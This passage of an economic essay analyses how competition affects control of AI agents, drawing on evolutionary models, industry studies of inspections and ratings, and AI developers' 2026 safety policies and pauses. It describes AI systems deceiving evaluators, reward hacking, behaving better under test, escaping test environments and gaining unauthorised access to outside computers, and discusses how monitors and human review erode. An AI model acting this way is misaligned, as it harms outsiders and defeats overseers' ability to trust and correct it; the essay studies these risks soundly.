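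The case that Ely and Szentes consider most realistic lies between these two. Hadfield and Koh give a reason to agree in *An Economy of AI Agents*, where they note that machine learning routinely leaves an agent's goals and behaviour opaque. In this intermediate case, the buyer of a machine sees a record of how many machines its maker produced, with a random error of up to *a* in either direction. Ordinary machines therefore have records between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and a record outside this range exposes a mutant.

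Suppose the market treats mutants as harshly as possible and scraps all the copies whenever the record gives a mutant away. If *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*, a mutant leaves on average

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

copies that escape. Mutants spread if this number is greater than 1.

For example, suppose the errors become steadily rarer as they get larger and vanish at 5 percent. A mutant that makes 1 percent too many copies is detected 2 percent of the time, so it leaves about 1.01 × 0.98 = 0.99 surviving copies and dies out. A mutant that makes 0.1 percent too many is detected only 0.02 percent of the time, so it leaves about 1.0008 copies and spreads. Cutting the excess to a tenth cuts the mutant's advantage to a tenth but its risk of detection to a hundredth. So however precise the records are, a mutant with a small enough excess can spread. Ely and Szentes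 conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium leaves people with nothing to consume.

This result concerns which equilibria are stable, not how long an unstable one lasts. In the example, the fastest-spreading mutant takes more than 550 rounds to double its numbers if the market scraps every machine it can identify. If errors can reach 20 percent, the fastest one takes only about 36 rounds. Better monitoring cannot make the efficient economy stable in this model, but it could keep it going for a very long time.

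The result also depends on large errors being very rare. If every error up to 5 percent were equally likely, a mutant that made 0.1 percent too many copies would be detected 1 percent of the time. It would leave only 0.991 copies on average, and mutants with a larger excess would do even worse, so strict scrapping could eliminate them all. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the error's probability density is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the edge of the range. Their assumption is more realistic for most measurements.

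Marginal Revolution suggested other changes to the model. Rising costs might stop machines from multiplying, people might offer the machines contracts instead of only destroying the mutants they detect, and mutants might spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. Rising costs alone may not help much, because limited electricity already makes each extra machine less productive in the model, yet consumers still end up with nothing. A contract would work only if the machine valued something people could offer or withhold.

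A larger limitation is that people in the model cannot rewrite software or build a clean machine from scratch. A firm that wants more AI agents today normally gets them from a developer that copies a version it has tested, and an agent that runs an online shop does not build its replacement. The model fits better where AI systems help build and train other AI systems, but even there developers can go back to an older version if they notice a fault in time.

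### Who does the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) base their reply to Hendrycks on this human role. They accept that AI systems can evolve, but argue that selfishness spreads only where it aids reproduction, and that people can select for other traits. Farmers and dog owners have favoured docile animals for thousands of years. Buyers of AI agents can likewise choose obedient and unaggressive ones, so even a highly competitive market need not produce selfish agents.

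This reply undermines Hendrycks's inference from competition to selfishness. If buyers abandon agents that ignore instructions, competition among developers selects more strongly for obedience, as the discipline claim predicts.

But breeders select for the traits they can see, and sometimes get other traits along with them. People who liked flat faces bred pugs that struggle to breathe. A firm choosing among AI agents sees sales figures and how polite and cooperative the agents seem, so it may end up with an agent that is good at seeming cooperative. Firms also compete with each other, so they may have to choose a faster agent over one that waits for orders, even if they would prefer the one that waits.

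Obedience also differs from oversight. Buyers most want an agent that does as it should without supervision, because supervision costs money. If they succeed in selecting obedient agents, they have less reason to keep paying people to watch the agents. Human oversight can therefore decline even if Boudry and Friederich are right about the agents, and firms may notice too late if an agent is less obedient than it seemed.

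Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's fear only if superintelligent AI systems reproduced without human supervision. Those systems would be competing in a truly Darwinian way and could gravely endanger human societies. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the subject in 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo evolution. According to Open Forum, such systems might lead to a major transition in evolution, of which there have been only seven or eight in nearly 4 billion years. In the title of his reply in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry rejects the idea that AI is close to escaping human selection.

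Human selection may not be enough, however, if AI systems design the candidates. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), each AI system designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them. A system's fitness is the amount it receives. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore models evolution as one-way movement along a branching tree of programs.

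Which program's line dominates in the long run depends on each program's lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows in each generation. Suppose people give program A three times as much computing power as program B, but A's line then grows by 10 percent per generation and B's by 20 percent. After 13 generations, B's line is larger. People who fund the program that performs best today therefore do not necessarily decide which line will dominate later.

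Fitness need not rise. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs only one successor, which is worse than the program that designed it. People can refuse to run the successor, but they have nothing better to run. Fitness does approach the highest level the programs can reach if that level is finite and every program has some fixed minimum chance of leaving a locked copy, one that produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached, much as a developer might keep an old model that works.

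This helps people if fitness measures what they want. Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. If capability can add up to 10 points and deception up to 2, the total can approach 12 only if both parts approach their maximum, so the programs become as capable and as deceptive as they can. They would still become as deceptive as they can if deception could add at most a tenth of a point.

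In this model, catching some lies is not enough to prevent deception. If evaluators catch and punish crude lies, those lies lower a program's fitness, but selection then favours the strategy with the highest net reward, which may be a subtler lie. Selection favours honesty only if no other strategy the programs can reach does better. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication, because wolves did not design their own offspring and had little to gain from studying the farmer's criteria.

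Harris suggests basing fitness on purely objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, so it might make the programs more honest. But it would not stop reward hacking, in which a program scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. It also would not rule out rare catastrophes. Even if nearly every program reaches the highest fitness, a few bad ones can outweigh all the benefits if the harm they can do has no limit.

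Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, merged code, and any response by the systems to what people do. It also has no firms, so competition could enter only by changing how people allocate computing power, for example by leading a laboratory to judge new systems after a day of testing instead of a month. If deception is more likely to succeed in a short test, competition would raise the reward for deception even if nobody wanted deceptive systems.

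### When human review costs more than it adds

Human control can also decline even if AI systems don't reproduce, deceive or seek power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. This dependence weakens as AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people. Competition pushes organisations to drop human involvement once it costs more than it contributes, even if no organisation wants people in general to lose influence.

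For example, suppose a bank's AI agent decides 1,000 loan applications a year and gets 100 wrong, at a cost of $1,000 each. A reviewer catches 60 of these mistakes but also overturns 18 correct decisions, each at the same cost. She saves the bank $42,000 and costs $20,000, so she is worth employing.

A newer agent gets only 30 decisions wrong. The same reviewer now catches 18 of them, but she sees more correct decisions and wrongly overturns about 19. Her review therefore makes the bank's decisions slightly worse, and with her salary included, it costs the bank about $21,400 a year. A competing bank that has dismissed its reviewer can offer cheaper loans.

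On these figures, dismissing her lowers the bank's agency costs, so competition reduces human control and rewards good control at the same time. But the figures may leave out her most valuable work. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance each year that the agent starts approving large loans to fraudulent companies, which would cost the bank $20 million, and that she would notice in time to prevent the loss. She then saves the bank an average of $40,000 a year and is worth keeping. Yet 98 percent of the banks that dismiss their reviewers would go ten years without this loss, and the reviewers would appear from those banks' records to have been unnecessary.

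What replaces the reviewer also matters. Suppose the bank installs an automated check that costs $1,000 a year, catches 24 of the 30 mistakes and overturns 5 correct decisions. The check saves the bank $18,000 a year after its own cost, so the agent is under closer control than before, with less human involvement. If the bank installs nothing, all 30 mistakes stand. A survey that counted human reviewers would show the same decline in both cases, although monitoring necessarily falls only when the bank installs nothing.

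The automated check may still be weaker than it looks from its record. It misses a fifth of the agent's mistakes, so six get through. A second check that also missed a fifth, independently of the first, would let only about one of those six through. But if both checks run on the same model, they may miss the same six. The reviewer misses two fifths of the mistakes, more than either check, but she would catch three or four of those six if her misses were unrelated to theirs. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots therefore matters most when a firm counts several copies of one model as several checks.

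The bank would not want her to read every application again, because she would still overturn too many correct decisions. It could give her only a small sample and the strangest-looking cases. It could also buy its second check from another developer, which may make the check somewhat independent without involving a human, though models trained on similar data may still share faults.

A check can also stop being useful once the bank uses it to choose agents. If the bank tries 20 agents and keeps the one that passes most often, it may pick an agent whose mistakes the check misses. The same thing can happen if a developer trains its model to pass the check. The pass rate then rises even if the decisions get no better. To find out whether the decisions have improved, the bank needs a test that wasn't used to choose or train the agent.

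Even a perfect automated check can only enforce the standard that somebody gave it. If the bank set the agent and the check to judge loans by whether borrowers repay within a year, neither would reject loans that ruin borrowers in the third year. A human reviewer might question the standard after speaking to a few borrowers, but she could change it only if the bank still employed her and let her do so.

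## Evidence from industries run by people

Nearly all measurements of how competition affects agency costs come from industries where the agents are people. Economists have mostly found less wasted money in firms with many rivals. But among firms that sell inspections, such as garages that test car emissions, they have often found that new rivals made the inspections laxer.

### Waste that owners pay for

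Competitive and concentrated industries differ in many ways, so differences in their profits or costs are weak evidence of how managers behave. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, instead studied 30 laws that American states passed between 1985 and 1991 to make hostile takeovers harder. Once a buyer's stake in a company passed a set size, these laws blocked mergers and asset sales between the two for three to five years. This gave managers in both kinds of industry more freedom to waste money, because they had less reason to fear that an outsider would buy the company and dismiss them.

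Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, and most companies in the sample had their headquarters in a different state. Giroud and Mueller could therefore compare companies in the same industry and region under different laws. Their data cover 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995. They measured competition mainly with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of an industry's firms, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten firms of equal size.

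After a law passed, the yearly return on assets of the companies under it fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points, against a typical return of 7.4 percent. In the least competitive fifth of industries it fell by 1.5 points, or $1.5 million a year for a company with $100 million in assets. In the most competitive fifth it fell by 0.1 points. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only in uncompetitive industries. Managers did not invest more or buy more companies, so Giroud and Mueller concluded that the managers wanted a quiet life and had stopped haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments. The lower return was a residual loss for the owners, although some of the money went to suppliers and workers.

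Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that these takeover laws are a poor guide to when managers became safer. Until 1982, 38 states had an earlier kind of takeover law that protected managers very strongly, so managers were already protected in many of the years treated as unprotected. Many companies also had their own takeover defences. Some lobbied for the laws. Washington State, for example, passed one in 1987 within two weeks of a corporate raider's announcement that it planned to buy shares in Boeing.

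In a 2015 draft of the paper, Karpoff and Wittry first estimated the laws' average effect in the usual way and found that returns fell by 1.7 points. When they accounted for other takeover laws, court rulings and lobbying, the effect shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Laws that let boards use "poison pills", which make an unwelcome takeover very expensive, were still associated with lower returns. So protection from takeovers may well lead to waste, even if these 30 laws did little by themselves. Baker (2025) is more sceptical, finding "scant evidence" in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* that such laws had any consistent effect on firms.

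Karpoff and Wittry retested the laws' average effect, not the difference between competitive and concentrated industries, so they did not refute Giroud and Mueller's main result. But that difference is evidence about competition only if the laws gave managers more freedom. If the laws did not, something else lowered returns in the concentrated industries.

Other studies support the discipline claim without using these laws. Giroud and Mueller cite Nickell (1996), who found that productivity grew faster in British manufacturing firms that faced more competition, and Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), who found poor management practices more common in uncompetitive industries. Both results are associations, which may have other explanations. Giroud and Mueller point out that firms with more rivals may grow more productive because they have more firms to learn from. Alchian's mechanism could also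 contribute, because average performance would rise if the worst-run firms in competitive industries closed, even if no manager changed his behaviour.

A sudden rise in the pound in 1996 allowed a more direct test. Imports became cheaper and British exports more expensive, so manufacturers in sectors open to trade faced more competition than those in sheltered sectors. *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?* (Cuñat and Guadalupe, 2005) compared pay at 22,183 manufacturing firms before and after the rise. In the more exposed sectors, directors' pay came to depend more on their firms' performance, and their fixed pay fell. Ordinary workers' pay changed little. The strong pound also hurt these firms' profits directly, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of lower profits. It also had no data on how closely the owners monitored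 anyone.

American evidence on pay is less favourable. Cuñat and Guadalupe cite a study by Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) that, if anything, found weaker incentive pay in less concentrated industries. They also cite DeFond and Park (1999), who found that firms in competitive industries replace their chief executives more often and rely more on comparisons with rivals in doing so. This supports the idea that owners can judge their agents better when their firms have competitors.

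### Checks that serve somebody else

In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests that the law requires. Drivers want to pass, while the benefit of a strict test is cleaner air for everyone. The state fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. They have good reason to please drivers, who can spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs.

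In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. A station's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so an extra rival lets through slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail.

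Two patterns are consistent with cheating, although nobody observed the mechanics doing it and areas with many stations may differ in other ways from areas with few. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when they had more stations nearby. New stations, which still had to find customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did.

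The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults just before the test, but this leaves some of the car's sensor checks unfinished. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two unfinished checks, but newer cars can have only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

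Evidence from Chile suggests that competition can do much more damage than the New York figure implies. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and it added competitors in 13 markets. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. After a rival entered, a car's chance of passing its whole inspection at an established firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the firms rejected half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 percent.

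The increase was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, and also found almost no effect. However, emissions readings in Chile cluster suspiciously just below the legal limits.

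The government mostly opened markets where the number of cars was growing, so some of the extra pollution might have come from other changes that came with this growth. Pass rates also began to rise six months before the new firms arrived. Barahona and colleagues think established firms knew a rival was coming and started building a reputation for easy passes. The early rise could also mean that something else in these markets was already changing.

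In credit ratings, the company that issues a bond pays an agency to judge whether it will repay, and investors use the rating for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch's share grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

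Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and these ratings explained less of the difference in bond yields and predicted default less well. In one version of the calculation, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

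Fitch might have grown fastest where the older agencies were already doing poor work, or where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found little sign that default was harder to predict in those industries, because companies' accounts predicted it just as well there. To address the possibility that the older agencies were already doing poor work, they also replaced Fitch's actual market share with a prediction of its growth based only on its 1995 share. Their results cover corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities involved in the financial crisis.

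They think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $3 million in fees by inflating its ratings, but there is a 10 percent chance that investors will find out and the agency will lose $50 million in future profits. The expected loss is $5 million, so the agency stays honest. If a new competitor halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million and inflating becomes worthwhile. Competition had also made it easier for issuers to go to another agency.

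Mortgage lenders check borrowers partly for their own benefit, but they can sell the loans and pass on the risk. In an early version of *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008) compared local mortgage markets in the United States before the subprime crisis. When large new lenders entered a market, the banks already there lowered their standards. Standards also fell more where lenders sold more of their loans to investors as securities.

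The main problem with this result is that new lenders had good reason to choose booming areas, where standards might have fallen anyway. In the version published in 2012, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues put more emphasis on demand. Where demand for credit grew faster, lenders turned down a smaller share of applicants and paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income. The study is therefore weaker evidence about competition than the studies of car inspections.

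### Whether one pattern fits both groups

The findings suggest that competition reduces waste that a firm's owners pay for, but weakens checks that benefit other people or take a long time to bring benefits. They do not show that competition makes firms lose control of their own staff. A mechanic who passed a polluting car probably did what his employer wanted. Bennett and colleagues describe the state as the principal, which hires the garage to supervise the driver, so the agency cost fell on the state and the public.

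Becker and Milbourn mention two other kinds of financial advice in which competition seems to have helped. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition had good effects among equity analysts, who forecast companies' results. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best.

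| What the firm does | Who gains most if it does it strictly | When mistakes show | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls its own costs | Its owners | Soon, in its accounts | Less waste |
| Tests car emissions | The public | Seldom | Laxer tests, if cheating is easy |
| Tests car safety | The driver and other road users | When something breaks | Laxer tests |
| Rates corporate bonds | Investors | After years | Less accurate ratings |
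| Forecasts company results | Investors, who pay indirectly | Within months | Better forecasts |
| Rates insurance companies | Their customers | After years | More informative ratings |
| Checks mortgage borrowers | The lender or whoever buys the loan | After years | Possibly laxer checks |

The analysts fit the pattern, since they work for the investors who use their forecasts and everyone soon learns whether they were right. Safety tests fit less well. Drivers have an obvious interest in knowing that their brakes work, yet in Chile the pass rate for safety rose by about 5 percentage points after a rival entered, as much as the rate for emissions. Drivers may want to know about faults but still prefer a garage that passes the car. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, and suggest that drivers notice faults even if the car passes, and repair them later or drive more carefully.

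The newer cars in New York are another exception. The public also gains from strict tests of those cars, but competition hardly weakened the tests. It therefore matters less who benefits from a check if cheating on it is difficult.

Differences in what paying customers want and can see may explain more of these cases. Drivers want a pass and issuers want a high rating, so competition leads to more passes and higher ratings. Investors want accurate forecasts and can soon tell whether they got them. A company's waste shows up in its prices, which customers see. But this does not explain why insurers' ratings improved, since insurers presumably like high ratings as much as other companies do. A second agency may have let people compare ratings and spot careless ones.

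Results for government bonds are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Stronger pressure from regulators reduced the tendency to inflate ratings. The effect of competition may therefore depend on which competitor gains market share and how much pressure regulators apply.

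None of these studies measures both how much firms waste at their owners' expense and how strictly the same firms carry out checks for others. The Chilean study comes closest, because it also looks at the service drivers receive. After a rival entered, inspections became 26 percent shorter, but the stations were no cleaner or better signposted. The shorter inspections might mean better service or less careful checking, and Barahona and colleagues could not tell which.

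### What carries over to AI agents

The executive in charge of an AI agent may well want the quiet life that Giroud and Mueller describe, even though the agent has no obvious desire for it. If the agent overpays suppliers by 3 percent, someone has to notice, test another agent and move the firm's work to it, and an executive who faces little competition may not bother. The evidence on waste by human managers therefore applies best to the people who choose and monitor AI agents.

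These people also respond to pay, as the directors Cuñat and Guadalupe studied presumably did. Paying an executive for this year's profit gives him a reason to replace a wasteful agent, but also a reason to drop a check that costs money every year and prevents a disaster once in fifty years.

The car inspectors and rating agencies resemble outside evaluators of AI systems more than they resemble the agents themselves. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that fails a model may lose its client. Chile's experience suggests that competition could be most dangerous when a developer goes from having one available evaluator to having two. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each market to a single inspector, or assigning drivers to stations and making them pay to switch. A regulator could likewise assign evaluators to developers.

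Having the users of evaluations pay for them would remove the conflict of interest, but this arrangement is hard to sustain. Rating agencies once charged investors, but switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying spread and investors could share ratings without paying. An evaluator's report is even easier to copy today.

Copying the agents can also make faults harder for an inspector to detect. A regulator who suspects New York garages of cheating can look for those that pass unusually many cars. Barahona and colleagues note that this stops working once firms cheat in similar ways, because none stands out. The same would happen if many firms rented one overly lenient AI model to check their work. But the developer can correct a known fault in every copy with one update, whereas the state has to deal with garages one by one.

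Human inspectors also roughly keep pace with what they inspect, one car at a time. If an AI agent handles 600 refund requests an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 20 people. A Chilean station shortened its inspections by about a quarter after a rival entered, but a firm with one reviewer could handle 20 times as many refunds if it stopped requiring a review of each. Firms are therefore probably more tempted to drop human checks on fast AI agents than the evidence from garages suggests.

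Automatic checks can keep up, and the newer cars in New York show that they can withstand competition if erasing the record does not help. For an AI agent, this would mean a log that neither the agent nor the firm using it can alter. But an automatic check fails if the system can recognise it. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes mathematical models in which fiercer competition led car makers to cheat more. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but an AI agent might learn in training to behave better under test without anyone intending it. Measurements on the road were more reliable than those in the laboratory, which is a reason to examine an agent's ordinary work as well as its test results.

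The evidence from industries run by people is weakest on failures that hit many firms at once, such as those caused by a hidden fault in an AI model they all rent. The studies of garages and managers average over thousands of firms that mostly failed separately, so they provide little evidence about this kind of risk.

Mortgage lending is the closest parallel, because loans from many lenders defaulted together when house prices fell. The defaults came too late to serve as a warning, but the share of applicants that lenders turned down could be measured from the start. For AI agents, the equivalent early measures would be how much of the agents' work a firm reviews and how much of the reviewed work is rejected.

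## What AI developers did under rivalry

AI developers are the principals of the systems they train and test. In 2025 and 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote down how they would respond if a competitor took more risks than they did. In the summer of 2026, both had to deal with agents that had broken into other people's computers. The race claim predicts that developers will weaken their safeguards when rivals get close, and that none will be able to slow down alone. The discipline claim predicts that a developer that loses control of its agents will lose business, and that fear of this loss will lead it to control them better.

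### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. One clause lets OpenAI lower these safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

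The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells a model that will help anybody attack a hospital's computers, attackers whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm. But a rival's badly controlled agents do not make OpenAI's agents safer. If the rival's agents have a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's have a 1 percent chance, the total risk is about 4 percent, and it rises to about 5 percent if OpenAI lets its own risk double. A strict reading of the condition about overall risk would forbid that increase. The condition about staying stricter than the rival is much weaker, since OpenAI could meet it with weak safeguards if the rival had almost none.

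OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause. It announced none in its August and September 2026 statements about Astra, the first model it rated as a critical danger in cyberattacks. The clause is evidence that OpenAI thought competition might one day force it to retreat, which is weaker than evidence that it did.

Anthropic retreated from a safety commitment, at least on paper. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, drops that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments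 "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The new policy still promises something in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
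| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The missing situation is a close race against a careless rival, in which Anthropic does not promise any delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, this situation is also the most dangerous, because the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The third row fits the discipline claim better, since Anthropic commits there to copying good practice from competitors.

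The policy has two weaknesses as evidence for the race claim. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it changed its rules because of a forecast, not because it had lost its position by being careful. A company that simply wanted to move faster could have given the same reason.

The policy also now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to have outsiders review it. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the old pledge was a form of bonding, and Anthropic has partly replaced it with monitoring by others.

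One of these reports shows why such monitoring matters. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, for eleven months, its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of such conversations at 133 million. Customers presumably did not know about the gap while it lasted, so they could not have punished Anthropic by switching to another provider.

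### The pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face and four unnamed services. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests. The harm fell mainly on outsiders, so most of it was an external loss.

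Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of these pauses, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

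| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research work in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet | Resumed task by task, with many Astra tasks still waiting on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 |
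| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning exercises | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |

These pauses contradict the strictest version of the race claim, that no developer can slow down alone. On August 14, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), without waiting for its main rival to promise the same.

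Anthropic disclosed its training pause only on August 31, though part of it probably coincided with OpenAI's. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of races, firms can stop safely only if they can see each other stop. For most of August, OpenAI could not see whether Anthropic had paused, so Anthropic's pause could not reassure it.

OpenAI reported that the new security rules brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped this monitoring could run six agents with the computing power OpenAI needs to run and monitor five. Before July, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest but not every training run in which models used tools, so it had been using less computing power on monitoring.

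Even so, a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a developer could sustain a year-long one. Neither company stopped all its research, and both resumed most of the paused work without any agreement between them. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system that it could not sufficiently safeguard, though OpenAI still decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards. By September 1, it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

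OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. It reported that in tests modelled on the July attack, Astra never tried to reach forbidden targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 percent of runs. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, so they do not show how either model behaves in ordinary use. Good test results can also mislead. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its own incidents revealed.

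A developer that delays a release can lose sales to a rival. But some of the work that delayed Astra also made it easier to sell, because business clients have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, regardless of how it affects outsiders.

### What made them stop

The published accounts of the pauses describe no developer that lost business after an incident. Such a case would be the best support for the discipline claim. In their statements, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned a lost customer, lower revenue or an investor who pulled out. In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Two weeks later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row.

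This is only weak evidence that no customers left. Business contracts are private, and a fast-growing company can lose clients and still report higher sales. But if either company lost business because of the incidents, the loss was too small to show in these accounts.

Customers who disliked the incidents also had few better alternatives. According to Axios, every major AI laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents. Alchian's argument implies that a fault shared by all competitors does not put any of them out of business.

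If anything, customers may have discouraged caution. Nolan writes that the companies wanted to look careful without slowing down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Stronger safeguards can also make a product more annoying to use. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers notice these interruptions but may never hear about the attacks that the checks prevented.

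Rivals also helped by sharing information. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. This resembles Holmstrom and Tirole's point that an owner can learn about her agent from what happens at other firms. OpenAI also shared details of the attack, which Anthropic used to design a simulation. Both steps depended on OpenAI's willingness to discuss an embarrassing failure. A developer that expected to lose customers by disclosing such a failure would have had more reason to keep quiet, which could have deprived its rival of this information.

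There is little sign that regulators forced either company to stop. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The federal review that both companies faced was also voluntary. The companies may still have hoped that acting early would spare them stricter laws.

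Keeping staff probably mattered more. Andrew Freedman, the head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics, including the head of safety systems, had recently left, although Axios does not say why.

Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and some researchers care how their employer behaves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In his experience, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

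Competition for researchers can discipline a developer even when its customers are indifferent, but only while the developer needs those researchers. If AI agents take over most research, researchers' threats to resign will have less effect.

The companies mostly said their own alarm was the reason. OpenAI cited the attack and the first signs of Astra's cyberattack abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," according to Axios. Anthropic added that its models might one day break out of its systems, which would endanger the company as well as others.

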